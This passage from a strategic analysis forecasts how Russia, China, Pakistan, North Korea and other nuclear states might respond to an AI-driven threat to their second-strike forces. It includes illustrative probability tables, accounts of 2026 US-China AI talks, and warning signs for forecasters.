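The leader could gain from accommodation because a frightened rival is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the threat to the rival's second strike raised the chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent a year, mostly through false alarms and hasty decisions. Over ten years, the total chance would rise from about 5 to 14 per cent. A treaty that removed the added risk would be worth signing if the leader valued primacy at less than about 9 per cent of what it would lose in a nuclear war. Even 9 per cent of that loss is a lot to risk for an advantage the leader might never use. But American officials might blame the danger on Russia or China and see no reason to make concessions to reduce it.

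The rival could also offer something in return. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed both to limit missile defences and to freeze their numbers of offensive missile launchers. China could offer to stop its build-up, and Russia could give up Poseidon or its plan for a nuclear weapon in orbit. Such offers would be worth most while the American lead in AI is small, because Washington can't yet be sure that it will be the one to benefit from having no limits. By the time the rival was desperate for a treaty, Washington would probably have lost most of its reasons to sign.

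Rendall and colleagues note that very advanced AI might help monitor arms control, and might even let states make binding commitments. That would ease the central problem in any settlement with a stronger state. But this is only a possibility so far, and the rival would have to trust a monitoring system that the leader had probably built.

### The American-Chinese dialogue on AI

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They discussed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

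Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House announced late on 25 September that the dialogue would continue and the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both plans and said that the next round would take place in November. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

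In mid-November there was still no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the November round had taken place. Trump and Xi did meet again in November, in Shenzhen, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips the same week. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

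None of this limits the sensors, satellites or software that might expose Chinese launchers. In a crisis, Beijing could still use the channel to ask, for example, whether an American AI had caused a Chinese warning system to fail, though Chinese leaders might not believe the answer. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised talks on nuclear risks in November (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Those talks would be a better place to discuss the safety of second-strike forces. According to RT's *Белый дом* (2026), the White House said that the three leaders had committed to maintaining strategic stability. That would be hard to do for long without discussing whether one of them can find the others' missiles.

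### What would favour each choice

A rival can combine a coalition with accommodation, as Xi did in May 2026 when he hosted Trump and Putin a week apart. The table lists conditions that would make a rival favor one over the other.

| Condition | Choice it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leader openly threatens both Russia and China | Coalition | Neither can expect safety by staying out |
| The leader threatens only one of them | Accommodation by the threatened state | The other has little reason to share the danger |
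| The rival expects to catch up within a few years | Living with vulnerability | It needs to avoid a crisis only until then |
| The leader's demands are limited and clear | Concessions | The rival can estimate the total cost |
| The leader demands disarmament or a change of regime | Coalition, or more dangerous measures | Concessions would cost the rulers everything |
| The leader doubts that its lead will last | Negotiated limits | It might need the same protection later |
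| A false alarm or crisis frightens both sides | Negotiated limits | The danger is no longer abstract |

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known example of such a fright. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct link between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But both could still retaliate, and a state leading in AI that felt safe from retaliation might learn a different lesson from a similar crisis.

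Accommodation would also be quicker than building a coalition. Two governments that trusted each other could share warning data within months, but joint submarine patrols in protected waters would take years of preparation. A rival that suddenly discovered its launchers were exposed could make a concession the same day. Live sharing of warning data, or visits by Chinese missile submarines to Russian ports, would therefore be better evidence of a serious coalition than another joint statement. A sudden Chinese or Russian offer to trade warheads for limits on satellites would suggest that the government making it had begun to doubt it could keep its launchers hidden.

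## Putting together a forecast for each nuclear state

A useful forecast specifies the state, the kind of threat, the response and a date, and gives each response its own probability. For example, a forecast might say that if the United States launches 100 new radar satellites by 2030, there is a 70 per cent chance that Russia will field new decoys for its mobile launchers within two years. Readers can later check that forecast against events, which they could not do with a prediction that Russia "will react strongly" to American AI.

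### Scoring the responses

The scores below are rough judgements based on the precedents and calculations so far.

| Response | How soon | Cost | Need for AI of one's own | Effect on survival | Risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding weapons better | Hours to two years; longer for tunnels | Low | Low, except for the best decoys | Large | Low, if leaders keep control of the warheads |
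| Building more weapons | Months to over five years | High | Low | Large if the new weapons can hide | Low |
| Developing a new kind of weapon | 7 to 20 years or more | High | Moderate | Large against missile defence, uncertain against sensors | Low to moderate |
| Launch on warning | Days with sensors, over a decade without | Low with sensors, high without | Low to moderate | None; the missiles leave before the attack arrives | High |
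| Delegated or automated launch | Days; years for an automated system | Low | None for delegation | None; more of the survivors can fire | High in a crisis |
| Covert sabotage | Months to years | Low | High for cyberattacks | Delays the threat | Moderate |
| Open attack on AI sites | Days | Possibly ruinous | Low | Delays the threat, if it works | Very high, though the war would hardly be an accident |
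| Coalition | Months for warning data, years for more | Moderate | An ally's AI can fill the gap | Small | Low to moderate |
| Accommodation | Days for a concession, years for a treaty | Mostly political | None | None directly, but an attack becomes less likely | Lowest |

Hiding weapons is the only response that is quick and cheap, protects the weapons, and adds little risk of accidental war, so nearly every rival should start with it. The other safe responses are mostly slow, so a rival can add them if it has ten years to prepare, but with ten days it can only hide weapons, make concessions or turn to the dangerous responses.

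The last column relies on three factors that CNAS thinks determine how risky a use of AI is: the role left to humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. A rival that let one program decide when to fire would do badly on the first two.

Some states lack the equipment for certain responses. For example, Pakistan has no early-warning satellites, and Britain has no truck-mounted missiles to disperse into forests.

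### One rival, three kinds of threat

This example uses an invented rival with 100 single-warhead mobile launchers, some warning satellites and no submarines. The rival keeps its launchers in garrison in peacetime. Every number in the table is illustrative, and the percentages are the chances that the rival adopts each response within two years of noticing the threat.

| | Slow and visible | Fast and visible | Hidden |
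|---|---|---|---|
| Time the leader needs to build the capability | 10 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Time the rival needs to notice | 1 year | 6 months | 3 years |
| Time to prepare | 9 years | 18 months | None |
| Launchers when the threat becomes real | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers that would survive an attack then | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better hiding | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Starting to build a larger force | 80% | 80% | 60% |
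| Launch on warning | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Delegated authority in a crisis | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Open attack on AI sites | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Sharing warning data with an ally | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Offering concessions or limits | 40% | 50% | 50% |

With nine years, the rival doubles its force, digs tunnels and builds decoys, and a fifth of its launchers would survive an attack. With 18 months, it has time for nets and some decoys, and a tenth of its launchers would survive. In the hidden case, an attack would catch almost every launcher in its garage.

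The probabilities in each column add up to far more than 100 per cent because the rival can respond in several ways at once. Their sum is the expected number of responses, about three for the slow threat and about four for each of the others.

The number of launchers that survive depends on how soon the rival notices the threat. If it noticed after six months instead of three years, it would have six months to disperse its launchers and buy nets, and perhaps five would survive instead of one. If it still took three years to notice, no more launchers would survive even if the leader needed two years to build the capability instead of one. The rival must also believe the evidence. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb on paper filters in 1949, yet some senior American officials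 still doubted it, and there is no comparable way to detect a breakthrough in AI.

To get a single forecast, weight the cases by their likelihood. Suppose a threat has a 60 per cent chance of being slow and visible, a 30 per cent chance of being fast and visible and a 10 per cent chance of being hidden. The chance of launch on warning is then about 44 per cent:

0.6 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 75% = 43.5%

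If the chance of a hidden threat were 40 per cent and that of a slow one only 30, the probability of launch on warning would rise to 57 per cent. The probability of better hiding would rise only from 92 to about 94 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about hiding without knowing much about the threat, but a forecast of launch on warning depends largely on how the forecaster expects the threat to arrive.

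The same is true of the risk that the rival fires by mistake or in panic. Suppose that risk over those two years is 0.2 per cent for the slow threat and 1 per cent for the fast one. For the hidden threat, suppose it is 1 per cent if the rival discovers the threat in calm times and 10 per cent if it does so during a crisis, and that one discovery in five comes during a crisis. If the threat is hidden, the risk is therefore 2.8 per cent. With the original weights, the overall risk is 0.7 per cent, and the hidden threat accounts for two-fifths of it despite having only a 10 per cent chance of being the one that arrives. Raising that chance to 40 per cent, as before, would roughly double the overall risk to 1.5 per cent.

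### Russia and China

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the AI leader poor odds of overcoming China's deterrent but better odds against Russia's, even though Russia's arsenal is larger and more varied. The essay's reason is that China has an AI industry it can use to keep repairing its second strike, and Russia has almost none.

For a surprise attack today, that ranking is clearly wrong. If 2 per cent of the warheads ready for use survived, Russia would have about 36 of its 1,796 left and China probably none of its 34 or so. Even if China had time to get all 620 of its warheads ready, the same 2 per cent would leave it with 12. Russia's mobile launchers alone could carry many times more warheads than China has ready. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 180 Yars launchers with up to three warheads each and 18 Topol-M launchers with one each, for a total of up to 558.

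The essay is about the longer run, in which China could end up with more surviving warheads than Russia. Suppose 10 per cent of Russia's ready warheads would survive an attack now, about 180, and 5 per cent of China's full stockpile, about 31. Suppose also that better American AI halves the surviving share every two years unless the rival keeps up. If China kept up completely and Russia not at all, China would have more survivors after about five years. If China's surviving share instead halved every four years, it would take about ten years. In the long run, therefore, how well each state keeps up matters more than how many warheads it starts with.

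Russia would probably keep up to some extent, because most ways of hiding a missile truck need little AI. Kristensen and colleagues report that at least five of its mobile missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding satellites. In 2023 the commander of the missile forces also described a future mobile missile designed for stealth, though he did not mention it in his next two annual interviews. Russia's lack of AI would be a bigger handicap in designing decoys to fool American software or checking its warning system for tampering. China could provide some help with those tasks.

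AI also wouldn't solve some of China's problems, such as Xi's reluctance to trust his missile officers with warheads. The essay predicts that Russia's economy will become obsolete and that its government may collapse as the Soviet one did, with the missiles still in place. Russia could be defeated that way, but this isn't really an argument that a strike could disarm it, since a poor state can still be impossible to disarm.

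Russia is harder to disarm than China now, and probably would be for several years after an American breakthrough. China could become the harder one to disarm if AI advanced quickly and China stayed close behind the United States. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, gives a reason to think China could stay close. He thinks AI has made it possible to track targets that once survived by moving, but that no technical advantage lasts long because others copy it or find something better.

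For a fast and visible threat, the two forecasts might look like this. The percentages are again illustrative.

| Response within two years | Russia | China | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hiding | 95% | 95% | None |
| Starting to build a larger force | 50% | 85% | China's missile industry is expanding; Russia's is late with its present orders |
| Heavier reliance on launch on warning | 75% | 55% | Russia's missiles already carry their warheads |
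| Conditional launch authority for officers | 45% | 10% | Russia inherited Perimeter; Xi has purged his missile force |
| Serious covert sabotage of American AI | 45% | 35% | China may gain more by copying |
| Offering negotiated limits | 60% | 35% | Russia would do worse in a long race |

The forecast for China is a 35 per cent chance of sabotage. This is lower than the 42 per cent that Delaney's estimate implies, because his estimate also covers fears unrelated to the second strike.

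In a crisis, Russia and China would also alarm the United States in different ways. Under Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, the conditions for nuclear use include enemy action against critical infrastructure that would disrupt a Russian nuclear response. An American cyberattack on Russian launch communications might qualify, even if nobody had fired a missile. China would have more visible steps to take before a launch. According to Kristensen and colleagues, analysts describe six stages of Chinese alert, beginning with everyday readiness. Bases next speed up launch preparations and tighten security, then move to full readiness. At the fourth stage, designated commanders may launch once a formal order arrives. A preparatory order with exact timings follows, and then the launch order. American officers watching China move through these stages might struggle to tell whether its government was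 acting out of fear or aggression.

Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger nuclear arsenal might make Chinese leaders less anxious about survival and so less likely to overreact.

### Pakistan and India

Pakistan offers the best evidence of how a smaller nuclear state responds to an enemy that is getting better at finding its weapons. *India's Counterforce Temptations* (Clary and Narang, 2019) compares what India could see in 2003 and in 2018. In 2003 its own satellites had a resolution of about 6 metres, enough to show a hangar but not a missile truck. By 2018 it had at least six satellites that could resolve a metre or less. It also had Israeli drones that could circle over much of Pakistan, and a drone with suitable radar could follow any launcher that left a storage site. Clary and Narang still thought India could probably find much, but not all, of Pakistan's long-range force.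 If India destroyed 90 per cent of it, perhaps five missiles would remain, so they also worried about Indian missile defence.

Pakistan has responded in several ways, with uneven results:

| Response | What Pakistan did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Went from about 140–150 in 2018 to 170 in 2023 | No increase since |
| Several warheads per missile | Tested the Ababeel in 2017 and 2023 to get past missile defences | Not in service by July 2025 |
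| Tunnels and mobility | Expanded garrisons, built launchers and added tunnels at a major storage complex | Probably the most useful so far |
| Dispersal of aircraft | Practised flying from other airfields and from motorways | Many more targets for India |
| Submarines | Tested the Babur-3 cruise missile in 2017 and 2018 | Still in development and testing |

Dispersing its aircraft is a cheap way for Pakistan to make an Indian first strike much harder. Clary and Narang counted 11 main air bases, another 24 airfields with long runways, and 43 more that some of the aircraft might be able to use. If India assigned two warheads to each main base and one to each of the other airfields, it would need 89, close to half of its present arsenal, before attacking any missiles. The Ababeel missile is a more doubtful investment because, as with a Russian silo missile carrying extra warheads, one hit can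 destroy several warheads.

The submarine programme has been slowest. According to NTI, Pakistan's navy chief said in 2003 that the country would not put nuclear weapons on submarines unless India threatened it. Naval News' *Pakistan Navy Commissions First Hangor-class Submarine in China* reports that the first of eight new boats entered service in April 2026, although four were planned by 2023. The submarine-launched Babur-3 missile has a range of only about 450 kilometres, so it cannot reach any major Indian city from Pakistani waters. Asia Times (2026) suggests that the new submarines may mostly carry conventional weapons.

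Pakistan may also be seeking help from its ally China. According to Quwa, a defence news site, a Drop Site News investigation in May 2026 reported that Pakistan had asked China to help it acquire a second-strike capability. One report of a private request is thin evidence, but such a request would make sense given how late Pakistan's own naval programme was.

In May 2025 India used conventional missiles to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. Officials reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls them, but the defence minister then said the meeting had never happened (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, 2025). Afterwards Pakistan put more effort into conventional forces (Tasleem, *How the Bomb Failed to Deliver Security in Pakistan*), which a forecaster who looked only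 at nuclear weapons would have missed. Nuclear spending didn't fall, though. Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear weapons spending rose 18% in 2025, faster than India* (2026) gives a campaign group's estimate of $1.5 billion for the year, against India's $2.8 billion.

The case is an imperfect guide. A review in South Asian Voices disputes Clary and Narang's view that India is moving towards counterforce, and Pakistan built some weapons, such as the short-range Nasr, in response to India's army. India has also never had an AI lead close to one that would worry Moscow. But if the United States had such a lead and gave India the resulting tracking data, Pakistan could face the same threat. It would probably scatter its warheads early in a crisis, and Clary and Narang warn that this would expose the warheads to theft by militants and push commanders towards early and massive use.

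India's position is improving. Peri (2026), in *The Coming of Age of India's Nuclear Triad*, explains that the third missile submarine, commissioned in April 2026, lets India keep one at sea at all times. But the missile now in service flies only 750 kilometres, and the 3,500-kilometre one is not yet ready. India will probably speed up work on its longer-range missile and its fourth submarine, due in 2027, whoever leads in AI. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2022 that India's safety against China would depend on how many accurate missiles China deployed and how well India hid its reserves. A Chinese lead in AI would threaten India more directly than an American one.

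India's choices would in turn affect Pakistan's. India may now have about 12 warheads on launchers in peacetime, and the Pakistani institute CISS (2026) warns that this could lead Pakistan to do the same. An American breakthrough might alarm China, China's response might alarm India, and India's might alarm Pakistan, so separate forecasts for the four states would miss part of the risk.

### North Korea, Israel, Britain and France

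*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the smaller arsenals would be much easier to overcome. This prediction is most convincing for North Korea. If each of its 60 or so warheads had its own launcher, and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average. If all three were then fired at the United States, and four interceptors together had a 96 per cent chance of stopping each, as assumed earlier, an average of 0.12 warheads would arrive. Missiles aimed at Seoul would be much harder to stop in time, so the threat to Seoul may protect Kim better than his intercontinental missiles do.

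North Korea lacks the sensors to rely on launch on warning, and it can't win a long arms race. Kristensen and Korda think it has enough material for at least 90 warheads, so some growth in its arsenal is nearly certain. It would probably also move its launchers more, lean on Russia and keep publicizing its law on automatic retaliation. Of all the rivals, it seems the most likely to plan on firing early, because it has the least reason to expect a chance to fire later. South Korea could trigger this response as well as the United States. It already plans for conventional strikes on the North's missiles, and the Modern War Institute asks what would happen if it also acquired AI tracking.

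Israel would be in danger only if its relations with the AI leader collapsed or an enemy obtained the leader's sensors. Its Dolphin submarines have four unusually wide torpedo tubes, which The Quint takes to be for nuclear cruise missiles. The obvious response would be to keep more of these submarines at sea. Since Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, outsiders might see only a busier submarine base.

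Britain and France have less to fear from the United States than from another state that copies American sensors. Suppose an enemy had a 5 per cent chance of finding any one missile submarine. A country with one submarine at sea would have a 5 per cent chance of losing all its deterrent at sea. A second submarine would cut that to 0.25 per cent if the risks were independent, but two submarines of the same class may share a flaw that makes them detectable. Both countries would therefore probably put another submarine to sea in a crisis and add aircraft over the following decade.

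Britain and France have already begun adding nuclear-capable aircraft, for reasons other than AI. Britain is buying 12 nuclear-capable fighters to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement from the early 2030s, and France plans two more nuclear squadrons by 2035. France's option is more independent than Britain's, which adds to British reliance on Washington. Neither country is likely to sabotage American AI. Asking the United States for data on what the new sensors can see would be faster than any weapons programme.

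### Warning signs and common mistakes

A sign is useful only if it would be much less common had the state chosen something else.

| Response | Strong sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| Better hiding | Launchers leave garrison at irregular times; new decoys appear | Vehicles under nets, which some Russian units use because their garrisons lack room |
| Larger force | New plutonium production and launcher factories | A parade of new missiles |
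| Launch on warning | Regular warhead deliveries to silo fields | More warning satellites |
| Delegation | Drills in which crews lose contact with headquarters and still launch | Boasts about automatic retaliation |
| Sabotage | The same unexplained fault at several AI sites | One data-centre fire |
| Coalition | Live sharing of warning data | Joint statements |
| Accommodation | A detailed offer to trade weapons for limits on sensors | A general call for peace talks |

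Suppose a forecaster gives China a 55 per cent chance of having adopted launch on warning. If more warning satellites would appear 90 per cent of the time with that policy and 70 per cent of the time without it, seeing them should raise the estimate only to 61 per cent. If regular warhead deliveries would appear 80 per cent of the time with the policy and 20 per cent without it, seeing them should raise the estimate from 55 to 83 per cent. The special units that store China's warheads and help move them to the missile brigades by road and rail are therefore worth watching. Details can also rule out an apparent sign of higher readiness. The covers that appeared over Chinese silos in 2024 were too low for crews to be loading missiles, though they might have suggested it.

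A rival may respond in several ways at once, though forecasters often look for only one. Pakistan tried at least five, and a forecaster who expected only submarines would have waited nine years for them while Pakistan relied mostly on tunnels and airfields to protect its arsenal.

The Cold War timetable is another poor guide, because events could move faster or slower than they did then. Software could create a threat in months, far faster than missile defence did. But Russian industry now builds some missiles more slowly than its Soviet predecessor, and Pakistan's stockpile grew much less than experts expected. In 2019 Clary and Narang cited conservative estimates that Pakistan would have up to 250 warheads by 2025, but it had about 170 that year.

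Different people within a state decide, pay and build, which a phrase like "China decides" obscures. China's Rocket Force had silos with faulty lids, and the leaders in Beijing may not have known. In July 2023 they replaced the force's two top officers with men from the navy and the air force. In India, weapons scientists advertised a missile defence with a 99.8 per cent chance of success before any government had decided to deploy it. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately the chances that the ruler wants a response, that the armed forces can carry it out, and that they will do so as ordered. If those chances were 80, 70 and 80 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions were met, the response would happen only about 45 per cent of the time.
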